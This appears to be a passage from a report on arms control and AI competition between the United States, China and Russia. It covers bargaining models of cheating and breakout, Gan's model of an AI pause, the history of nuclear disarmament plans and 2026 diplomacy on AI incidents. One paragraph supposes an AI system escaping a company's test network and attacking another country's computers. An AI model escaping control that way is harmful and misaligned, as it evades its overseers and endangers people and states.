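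Whether the threat works depends on how much a state values the future. The discount factor, *d*, is what a payoff one period from now is worth relative to the same payoff today. A state that cheats for *k* periods before its rival notices earns 5 in each of those periods and 1 in every period afterward. Complying is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5(1 − dᵏ) + dᵏ, which simplifies to dᵏ ≥ 0.5.

A government has reason to keep an agreement only if its discount factor, *d*, is at least 0.5 when its rival would notice cheating after one period, or at least 0.84 when the rival would take four. For a government with a discount factor of 0.7, permanent cooperation is worth 10, while cheating is worth about 7.3 if the rival notices after one period and about 13.5 if it takes four. That government would therefore keep the agreement only if it was well monitored. Leaders who expect to lose office soon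 may care less about the future than their countries do, which makes slow detection more dangerous.

The calculation also assumes that punishment automatically follows detection. The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank skeptical of arms control, argues that the United States is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process (NIPP 2026). If a rival expects that reluctance, it will care about how long the United States takes to respond, which may be much longer than inspectors take to find a violation.

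A decisive breakout removes the threat of later punishment. Breakout is a rapid move past agreed limits, in secret or after withdrawal, to gain an advantage before others can respond. Suppose the cheater then earns 5 in every later period. That is always more than the 3 from keeping the agreement, so even the most patient government would gain by cheating. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most of all like to shoot the other in the back. Because the victim could not retaliate, expecting to be neighbors for a long time would not deter either of them.

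Protection then depends on catching the breakout before it succeeds. If the rival does so with probability *q*, the cheater earns 1 per period from then on, and otherwise it earns 5. Leaving aside what it gains before discovery, cheating is worth 5 − 4*q* per period on average, so complying, which earns 3, is at least as good only if *q* is at least 0.5. The discount factor no longer affects the result, which depends on whether inspectors can work faster than the cheater. Second-strike capability also helps, because it leaves a state that has lost the AI race with a way to punish the cheater.

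### Inspections that expose targets

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that more intrusive inspection often prevents rivals from reaching an agreement, even though it seems the obvious remedy for slow detection.

In one model, one state may arm in secret and another may monitor it. A deal requires that the monitor have a good enough chance of catching violations to deter cheating, and that the inspected state be confident that what inspectors learn won't help its rival win a war. An inspector who visits a base to check for banned weapons also learns its layout and defenses. A Belfer Center seminar notice, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, makes the same point about information that reveals other capabilities or targets. If the monitor needs more inspection than the other state can safely allow, no deal is possible, even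 if neither side wants to cheat.

The trade-off between openness and security is especially severe for mobile missiles. China could prove how many launchers it has by showing inspectors where each one is, but the launchers' survival depends on keeping those locations secret. A state with many missile submarines could more safely be open about its mobile launchers because it would rely on them less.

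Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three historical cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq by their account had nothing to hide, but it obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it feared the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments were left unsure whether Iraq had given up its weapons programs, and that uncertainty contributed to the 2003 war.

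Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful agreement of the period limited only large warships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside, and agreed to inspections only in the rare cases where the risk seemed small. Coe and Vaynman estimate that these two arms races and one other account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries.

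Limits on military AI would be hard to verify. A state may find a rival's large data center with spies and satellites, but it can't easily tell what the chips are computing, and inspectors who could tell might learn commercial and military secrets. The same chips also do civilian work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma this creates for dual-use technologies, where states may want to limit military competition without giving up valuable civilian applications. Much therefore depends on whether engineers can build inspection techniques that check a specific limit and reveal little else.

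### Gan's clock

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan considers both how fast a country could break out of an agreement and how much it costs to catch the breakout. In Gan's example, two countries agree to stop advancing their most capable AI for 36 months while they continue safety research. The follower is six months behind the leader. At the start, about 81% of the follower's progress comes from absorbing the leader's ideas, and the rest comes from its own research.

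If the follower cheated from the first day and the leader stayed paused, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, longer than its six-month lag, because it has less left to copy as the gap closes. The leader would have those 12 months to discover the secret program and restart its own.

Compute doubles every six months during the pause, so a secret program that starts later has more compute. If the follower started one after a year of compliance, it could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7 months, even though the visible gap between it and the leader would be the same as on the first day.

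Gan then values survival at 1 for each country and control of what follows at 4, split equally unless one side breaks out. The assumed chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. After development and waiting costs, each country gets 2.5 from cooperation, 3.2 from a breakout that the other fails to answer, and 1.0 from a race. A country that keeps waiting while its rival advances gets 0.6, so it does better to restart if it discovers the breakout in time. That reduces the cheater's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive when the chance of timely discovery reaches (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.

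Monitoring produces discoveries at random, at an average rate of *m* per month. The chance of at least one discovery within a response time of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches 32% when *mw* is about 0.383. A shorter response time therefore requires more monitoring. But neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating (2.5) instead of racing (1.0). At Gan's assumed price of 27 per unit of *m*, that limits *m* to 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. The response time must then be at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months, and the follower's catch-up time falls below that after month 18.9. More monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but it would cost more than either country gains from the agreement.

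| Change to Gan's example | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | 6.89 | never |

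Matched safety research makes the agreement more valuable to keep because it lowers the chance of catastrophe under cooperation, from 10% to 6.8% in the example. The 31.8-month limit, unlike the others, marks the point when only 4.2 months of the pause remain. That is too little time for a secret program to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule, so Gan's game no longer applies. In the last row, the follower would need only 4.4 months to catch up even on the first day, so the agreement can't start at the original monitoring cost, though it could at half that cost.

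These dates are not forecasts. Gan says that there is no evidence for what values to assign to survival and control, and other reasonable inputs change the results greatly. Many of the inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI is much more dangerous than in the main example. With that scenario's risks, a race has an 80% chance of catastrophe. A country that discovered cheating early in the pause would then rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart isn't believable, and the agreement can work only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

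Gan also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that time shrinks as compute grows, the main limit can fall from 18.9 months to 12.4. Gan counts being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat, although in the same simulation a leader that restarts on schedule still reaches the final level of AI first.

In this model, monitoring can deter cheating even with only a 32% chance of discovering it in time, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% at the start of the pause would take a discovery rate of about 0.19 per month, more than three times the rate either country would pay for. The model's price for monitoring also includes only the resources used. If inspectors could expose military secrets, as Coe and Vaynman fear, a country might refuse monitoring even if it cost almost nothing.

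Gan's finding that response times shrink during the pause is more reliable than the dates, because it follows from the growth of compute. It holds in every variation Gan tries that starts with any response time. Inspections that are adequate when an agreement begins can therefore become too slow, even if neither side cheats. A long pause would need inspections that become faster over time, or a limit on the growth of compute itself.

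### Politics, mistakes and trust

All these models treat a state as a single rational decision-maker. Fearon set aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while others suffer the harm, and leaders who reason badly, although he thought both important. Coe and Vaynman respond to explanations based on domestic politics by arguing that hawks would have less to object to if thorough inspection were safe. They may be dismissing those explanations too quickly, since a politician can oppose a sound treaty for reasons unrelated to inspection. Domestic politics can also help. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), describes how leadership changes and social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary.

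Mistaken beliefs are harder to resolve through bargaining than secrets are. A rational leader who sees an opponent stand firm should wonder whether the opponent is stronger than expected. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis lowered their estimate of their chances of victory because an opponent stood firm. Leaders could be at least as stubborn about AI, since they have no past wars involving it to learn from.

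Inspectors can miss cheating or accuse an innocent state. Both Coe and Vaynman's model and Gan's include the first kind of error but not the second. If a monitoring system had a 1% chance of making a false accusation each month, the chance of at least one during a 36-month pause would be about 30%. A government that restarted its program after every accusation would probably destroy some agreements that both sides were keeping, but waiting for certainty would give a real cheater more time.

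Even accurate and affordable inspection doesn't guarantee cooperation. In Gan's model, a race remains a stable outcome at every level of monitoring, because a country that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too. Cooperation also requires trust or some other reason to expect compliance, which the model doesn't supply. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal before the details of enforcement matter, and that each may hold out for better terms.

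Chance also plays a part. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin landed heads. Hidden information and shifting power are present in many rivalries that never lead to war, so their presence between Washington and Beijing is reason to expect hard bargaining but only weak evidence that it will fail.

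## What happened to earlier long-range plans?

Bargaining theory explains how rivals can miss a deal that would help both, but not which kinds of plan they are likely to agree on. History offers some evidence on that. Since 1946, governments and campaigners have proposed six well-known long-range plans to end or contain nuclear rivalry, and none reached its goal. Over the same period, the nuclear powers agreed to narrower treaties, some of which lasted about thirty years.

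### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and the new United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to decide how to control them. The American position grew out of a report published that March by a committee led by the diplomat Dean Acheson and a panel of advisers led by David Lilienthal. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the report's main author.

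The advisers assumed that inspectors alone couldn't stop cheating, because the same mines and plants could supply power stations or bombs. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Any such plant run by a national government would then break the rules, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so no country would end up with all of them if the system collapsed.

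President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan. Baruch kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies and made enforcement tougher. His speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), set out a sequence of steps but gave no dates for them. States would first agree on a charter. The Authority would then survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of dangerous plants in stages, while the United States released more information as the stages advanced. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only when the controls worked and the punishments were in place.

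That order favored the United States. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes it as a hidden American veto. The Soviet Union would have revealed its resources first, and the United States could then have abandoned the plan, keeping both its bombs and the new intelligence. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared the plan to a card game in which the United States asked to see the Soviet Union's only two cards before deciding whether to keep playing. Those cards were American ignorance of Soviet atomic research and of Soviet uranium deposits.

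The other dispute was about Baruch's proposal that the great powers give up their Security Council veto over punishing violations of the atomic agreement. He wanted this because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates received the speech warmly but privately called the veto clause unrealistic.

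Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the clause pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond, even with war, whether or not the Council voted for it. They were probably right about open violations, but the veto mattered more in disputed cases. The United States and its allies dominated the Council, so without a veto they could have found the Soviet Union guilty on weak evidence.

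On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban atomic weapons immediately and destroy their stocks within three months of the agreement taking effect, while a committee worked on how to enforce the ban. The United States rejected this because it would have had to give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico supported Baruch's approach that day, according to a cable home from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946).

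| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the US bombs go | In the last stages | After controls and punishments are working | Within three months |
| Main safeguard | International ownership of dangerous plants | International control of dangerous plants, with more inspection | A ban, with control to follow |
| Response to violations | Openness and cooperation | Swift punishment, with no veto | National laws, and a Security Council with the veto |

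The Soviet position later softened, at least on paper. In August, Gromyko was still arguing that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*. In October, a scientific adviser warned Soviet leaders that they appeared to oppose all verification. In November, Foreign Minister Molotov suggested permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved. The historian David Holloway traces this exchange through Stalin's cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

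On 30 December the Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The vote had little effect because the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council. The talks continued through two more reports and an admission of stalemate in May 1948, until they were suspended in November 1949 (Wu, 1972, *The Baruch Plan*). By then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

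### Could any version have succeeded?

Some evidence suggests that a softer plan had a chance. Summerscales (2026) writes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that Soviet officials were cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal report before they rejected Baruch's version. Oppenheimer called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". He held the Soviet government largely responsible for the failure, but he also criticized American leaders for relying on UN committees instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly.

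Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan failed for so many reasons that better diplomacy wouldn't have saved it. In August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash program to build a bomb, and he opposed foreign inspections. American officials wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe, and many expected their monopoly to last for years. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to the Soviets like preparation for an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine success only in very different circumstances, for example if the two countries had been equally strong or if Stalin had died in 1945 and his successors had been more accommodating.

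Their view fits the evidence better. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin wouldn't have given up building a bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't give up his. If that is right, neither leader believed the other would disarm, so a fairer order of steps would not have removed the main obstacle. But this is one official's recollection, and historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

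Even if every government had signed the plan and kept its promises, the Authority could have lost much of its control within about a decade. The planners thought uranium was rare enough for one agency to control, but by the 1950s it had proved much more abundant, as Summerscales points out. The Acheson–Lilienthal advisers also hoped to "denature" nuclear fuel so that nobody could easily use it in a bomb, which Zaidi and Dafoe say is not technically possible.

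### Later plans

In September 1961 the American negotiator John McCloy and the Soviet diplomat Valerian Zorin agreed on principles for general and complete disarmament. States would keep only the non-nuclear forces they needed for internal order and for a UN peace force. They would disarm in stages with fixed time limits, and each stage would start only after inspectors had verified the previous one. The inspectors would have unrestricted access, which no state could veto.

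The two men disagreed about what inspectors could count. McCloy wanted them to check the weapons each side kept as well as those it destroyed, since a state could otherwise destroy old bombers in public and hide new ones. Zorin regarded inspection of the remaining forces as spying. This was the conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, and the principles didn't resolve it. In 1962 each government presented its own draft treaty in Geneva. The Soviet draft would have abolished all means of delivering nuclear weapons in the first stage, while the American one began with a 30% cut. By the mid-1960s the negotiators had mostly turned to smaller measures.

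In the Basic Principles, signed in Moscow in May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev promised to avoid military confrontations, show restraint and not seek "unilateral advantage" at each other's expense. They didn't define "unilateral advantage", and the document had no stages, deadlines or verification. In October 1973 the United States put its forces, including its nuclear forces, on higher alert because it feared that Soviet troops would intervene in the Arab–Israeli war. American critics such as Senator Henry Jackson argued that Moscow was using the improved relations as cover for expansion. Little remained of the understanding after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979.

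Mikhail Gorbachev's plan of January 1986 was much more specific. In its first stage, lasting five to eight years, the United States and the Soviet Union would each halve the nuclear weapons that could reach the other's territory, keep no more than 6,000 warheads on those that remained, and remove their medium-range missiles from Europe. Britain and France would not expand their arsenals. From 1990 the other nuclear powers would join in, and all would eliminate their short-range nuclear weapons. A last stage, starting by 1995, would eliminate all remaining nuclear weapons by the end of 1999. Gorbachev accepted on-site inspection, which Soviet leaders had long resisted.

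Gorbachev also required both countries to give up weapons in space, which would have stopped Ronald Reagan's missile defense program, the Strategic Defense Initiative. At Reykjavik that October, the two men discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons within ten years. The talks collapsed because Gorbachev wanted to confine the program to the laboratory for a decade and Reagan refused. Britain and France also did not want to give up their arsenals, and Margaret Thatcher soon pressed Reagan to return to more limited goals.

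Two years later, India's prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, presented the UN General Assembly with a three-stage plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2010. The United States and the Soviet Union would halve their long-range arsenals by 1994, and all countries would stop making nuclear weapons and material for them. The other nuclear powers would join the reductions during the rest of the 1990s, and countries would eliminate the remaining weapons between 2001 and 2010 under a single international verification system. Countries close to having nuclear weapons would promise not to build them. The United States and its allies still considered nuclear deterrence essential. The special session at which Gandhi spoke ended without an agreed final document, and India tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

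The Global Zero campaign, founded in 2008 by former officials and other public figures, published a plan to eliminate nuclear weapons by 2030. The United States and Russia would cut their arsenals to 1,000 warheads each by 2018 and 500 by 2021, while the other nuclear powers froze and then reduced theirs. All of them would sign a treaty by 2023 and then dismantle their remaining warheads, with short-notice inspections and tighter controls on civilian nuclear fuel. The economist Thomas Schelling objected that countries would still know how to build bombs after disarming, so former nuclear powers might race to rearm in a crisis. Russia also resisted cuts below the New START limits while American missile defenses remained unrestricted. By January 2026, both countries still had several thousand warheads.

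### Narrower agreements

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defenses against long-range missiles. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site, and in 1974 they reduced that to one site each. They feared that strong defenses could tempt either side to strike first. Each monitored the other mainly by satellite. By 2001 the George W. Bush administration was more worried about small arsenals, such as one that North Korea might build, and wanted defenses that the treaty prohibited. It withdrew from the treaty in June 2002, and Russia declared the next day that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty that would have cut long-range forces. The research institute Chatham House dates the decline of US–Russian arms control to the American decision to withdraw.

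The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and inspectors visited the sites. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violating the treaty too. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. The treaty ended in August 2019, when the American withdrawal took effect.

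The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, has lasted longest. It recognizes five nuclear powers and commits them to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept international inspections, and in return they gain access to peaceful nuclear technology. Its initial term was 25 years, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested a bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Alliances that protect non-nuclear states probably also helped limit the spread.

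| Plan or treaty | Aim | Duration | Why it ended or lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | International control of atomic energy | Talks from 1946 to 1949 | Neither side would give up its advantage first |
| McCloy–Zorin principles | General disarmament | Talks from 1961 to the mid-1960s | Disputes over inspection and the size of the first cuts |
| Basic Principles | Restraint between the superpowers | 1972 to about 1979 | Vague promises and conflicts in other countries |
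| Gorbachev's plan | Abolition by 2000 | Main talks in 1986 | Dispute over missile defense |
| Gandhi's plan | Abolition by 2010 | No negotiations followed | The nuclear powers showed little interest |
| Global Zero plan | Abolition by 2030 | Missed its first targets | US–Russian rivalry |
| ABM Treaty | Limits on missile defense | 1972–2002 | The United States wanted new defenses |
| INF Treaty | Ban on a class of missiles | 1988–2019 | Alleged Russian cheating, with China outside the treaty |
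| NPT | Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons | 1970 to the present | Most members benefit from others' restraint |

### Do modest treaties work better?

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, suggests that a monopoly over a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement, and the record seems to support this. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, draws a similar contrast between the Baruch Plan and the arms limitation agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union reached in the 1970s.

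But comparing six proposals with three treaties favors the treaties, because governments had already concluded them. Many modest proposals failed too. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II limits on long-range weapons in 1979, but the US Senate never approved them. START II never took effect. The treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force. A fair comparison would need to include every modest proposal, even those that never became treaties.

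Six failures are also too few to show that comprehensive plans can't work. If each plan had a 20% chance of reaching its goal, independently of the others, all six would fail about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). The same Soviet–American rivalry affected most of the plans, so they provide even less evidence than six independent cases would. Some of the proposals may not have been sincere. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think the Soviet government never expected the United States to accept Gromyko's plan, and that by mid-1946 American officials were negotiating largely for propaganda.

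Timing could also explain part of the difference. Washington and Moscow signed the ABM and INF treaties when their relations were improving, whereas the Baruch talks took place as the Cold War was beginning. At least one fairly comprehensive agreement has succeeded. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans an entire class of weapons in nearly every country and provides for inspections. Its members finished destroying their declared stocks in 2023. Governments probably found this ban easier to accept because they considered chemical weapons much less useful than nuclear ones.

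Ambitious plans have also helped produce modest treaties. The INF Treaty removed the medium-range missiles that Gorbachev had included in his first stage, and the START I treaty of 1991 set the same ceiling of 6,000 warheads as that stage, though under special counting rules. Reagan and Gorbachev had come close to agreeing on both measures in Reykjavik. But Reagan had already proposed eliminating medium-range missiles in 1981, so that idea didn't come from Gorbachev's plan. The plan also delayed the INF Treaty, because Gorbachev made the treaty conditional on limits to missile defense. Negotiations moved quickly once he dropped that condition in February 1987. His willingness to discuss deep cuts and inspections helped, but tying every issue together made agreement harder.

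The earlier plans also had lasting effects. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the NPT's inspections, is a weaker version of the Authority that Acheson, Lilienthal and Baruch proposed. The committee in Geneva that failed to agree on general disarmament later negotiated the NPT.

The modest treaties were also less durable than the simple lesson implies. The ABM and INF treaties lasted about 30 and 31 years, and New START expired this year with no successor. The NPT has lasted the longest. It also has the most members and commits its nuclear members to pursue disarmament. This record supports starting with a measure that benefits each side even if nothing follows it. It is much weaker evidence against setting a long-range goal, as long as the early steps don't depend on reaching it.

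### Limits of the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from this history, along with objections to the comparison. AI has uses throughout the economy, and private companies do most of the development. It is also harder to detect than nuclear material and may change faster than institutions can respond. Governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the destruction of Hiroshima left little doubt about the atomic bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the Baruch talks are a single case, in which one large shock might have changed the outcome. They therefore put more weight on how officials reasoned than on how the talks ended.

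Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even if the two differ greatly. Researchers can use the comparison to describe strategic competition, identify approaches that might fail, and discuss ambitious proposals more easily. This defense is strongest for concepts and proposals, which researchers can judge on their merits. Warnings require more similarity because, unless the same obstacles are present, the failure of the Baruch Plan is no reason to expect a similar AI plan to fail. Hatz's sample also leaves out works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case in depth, so it is better evidence of how people use the comparison than of whether they should.

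Some of the obstacles look similar. A plan that requires one country to reveal its secrets while the other keeps its lead would probably seem as unfair to Beijing now as Baruch's did to Moscow in 1946. The history of uranium also suggests that a plan to control AI through advanced chips could fail, because a scarce input may not stay scarce. Chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and a thief who copies a trained AI model doesn't need the chips used to train it.

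The nuclear treaties may also be a poor guide in how they came about. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, more warheads add little to its security, so it has less reason to resist limits. Zaidi and Dafoe, however, see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being strategically valuable. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, argue that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. If AI rivals never reach a comparable balance, even a modest treaty could be harder to reach than one on nuclear weapons was.

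## What have Washington, Moscow and Beijing agreed, and what could follow New START?

Since 2024 the three largest nuclear powers have agreed on several statements, some future talks and a channel for emergency messages about AI. They haven't agreed to cap any weapon or any AI system.

### The last years of New START

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima that November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written to prepare for a new round of talks, describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two governments. The Lima statement covered the decision to launch but not the software that warns leaders of an attack or drafts their options, and Russia had no part in it. The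 Geneva talks did not continue after the administration changed in Washington. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on AI in nuclear command.

New START was already failing by then. The Quincy Institute's *Strategic Prudence and Extending New START* describes how the treaty once worked, with 18 on-site inspections a year and hundreds of notices about changes in each side's forces. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, which ended the inspections and data exchanges, and the United States stopped its own that June. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. Satellites still showed each side the other's silos and bombers, but not how many warheads each missile carried. The State Department told Congress that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

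In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's central limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. He said the arrangement would fail if Washington upset the balance of deterrence, for example by preparing to put missile interceptors in space. Woolf (2026) points out in *Four options for arms control after New START* that Putin didn't offer to restore the data exchanges. Trump told a reporter that the offer sounded like a good idea, but Woolf found no sign of further talks about it. In January 2026 Trump told the New York Times, "If it expires, it expires," and said he wanted a better agreement that included other countries. The Kremlin was still waiting for an answer five days later.

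There was a reasonable case for accepting Putin's offer. A mutual promise would have given the two countries a year to negotiate, and the Quincy Institute cites a poll in which 85% of Trump's voters favored it. *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* (Fella, Mayhew and Selezneva, 2025) argued that Washington could accept and still make a counterproposal. Opponents replied that the United States couldn't check Russia's warheads and would be limiting its own forces while China built up. The lack of inspections was a weak reason to refuse, since there had already been none for more than two years. Putin's condition on missile defense was a bigger problem, because any progress on the American program would have given Russia an excuse to stop complying.

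### The American demand and the Chinese refusal

The Trump administration set out its position in February 2026, as soon as New START expired. *Back from the Brink* (Peczeli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the main statements. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that limits on the United States and Russia alone can no longer bring stability, because China is expanding its arsenal quickly and in secret. He wanted future agreements to be verifiable and include more countries. Under Secretary Thomas DiNanno added that they must cover all of Russia's nuclear weapons, including shorter-range ones and new types that New START never counted. Assistant Secretary Christopher Yeaw argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges every nuclear power to negotiate on disarmament, so China can't leave that duty to the United States and Russia while it builds more weapons.

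China says its arsenal is too small for it to join three-way arms control talks with the United States and Russia. When Trump called for three-way "denuclearization" talks in August 2025, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that it was "neither reasonable nor realistic" to expect China to join. In a white paper that November, China asked the countries with the largest arsenals to make deep cuts first. According to Woolf, China has also turned down informal talks about its nuclear forces. Chinese and American officials held arms control consultations in November 2023, but these achieved little, and China later suspended them over US arms sales to Taiwan.

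China has proposed that all five permanent members of the UN Security Council adopt its policy of no first use, a promise never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. If all five kept the promise, none of them could deliberately start a nuclear war. The European Council on Foreign Relations commentary *From declaration to feasibility* notes that critics call the idea unenforceable and possibly counterproductive. A missile meant for retaliation looks the same as one meant for a first strike, so inspectors couldn't confirm the promise in peacetime, and a leader losing a war could break it within minutes. The United States keeps the option of first use partly to protect its allies, some of which might want their own bombs if it gave that option up. China could make its own pledge more convincing by showing that its forces aren't ready to fire first, but that would require openness it has so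 far refused.

### The AI channel and the "Super Intelligence Dialogue"

Washington and Beijing have moved faster on AI, perhaps because neither has had to limit anything. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). In September, as US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng prepared for Xi's visit to Washington, the American side proposed that each country notify the other of significant AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes these exchanges as part of wider trade consultations.

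Trump and Xi then agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a "US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

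Suppose an AI system escapes from an American company's test network and begins to attack Chinese computers. Chinese officials might mistake this for a US government operation and retaliate. The United States could quickly send them a message explaining what had happened and how to stop the attack. But it would have to admit a failure and perhaps reveal what the system could do, and China would have to believe the message. A government could also send such a message to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. Agreeing in advance on what these messages must contain, such as technical details the other side can check, would help with these problems.

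Neither the channel nor the dialogue slows the competition. Trump said after the September summit that the United States led China by at least a year, that he wasn't "going to be putting on brakes", and that he wouldn't open American AI to China while it was ahead. Bessent told an audience in November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). That agenda fits Trump's position because each side can share testing methods without giving up its models.

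It is unclear whether the dialogue has formally met. The White House expected the next session by November, and Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen that month, as Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported. Trump and Xi discussed AI there, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes only a pledge of closer cooperation, and no separate session of the dialogue.

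### The four points of the Shenzhen declaration

Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and issued a declaration with four short points. The full text is in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026).

First, the leaders committed to reforming the United Nations so that it responds better to global challenges. They named no specific reform and didn't mention the Security Council veto, which all three countries hold. Second, they said they planned to produce and supply more refined petroleum. Third, they stressed the immunity of state officials and agreed that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction. The court has issued an arrest warrant for Putin over alleged war crimes in Ukraine.

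Only the last point concerns nuclear weapons. The three leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and said their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

The statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" is a poor guide to what leaders do after making it, because their actions depended on what they wanted to do next. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first issued it in 1985 and signed the INF Treaty two years later. All five permanent members of the Security Council repeated it in January 2022, and Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine the next month.

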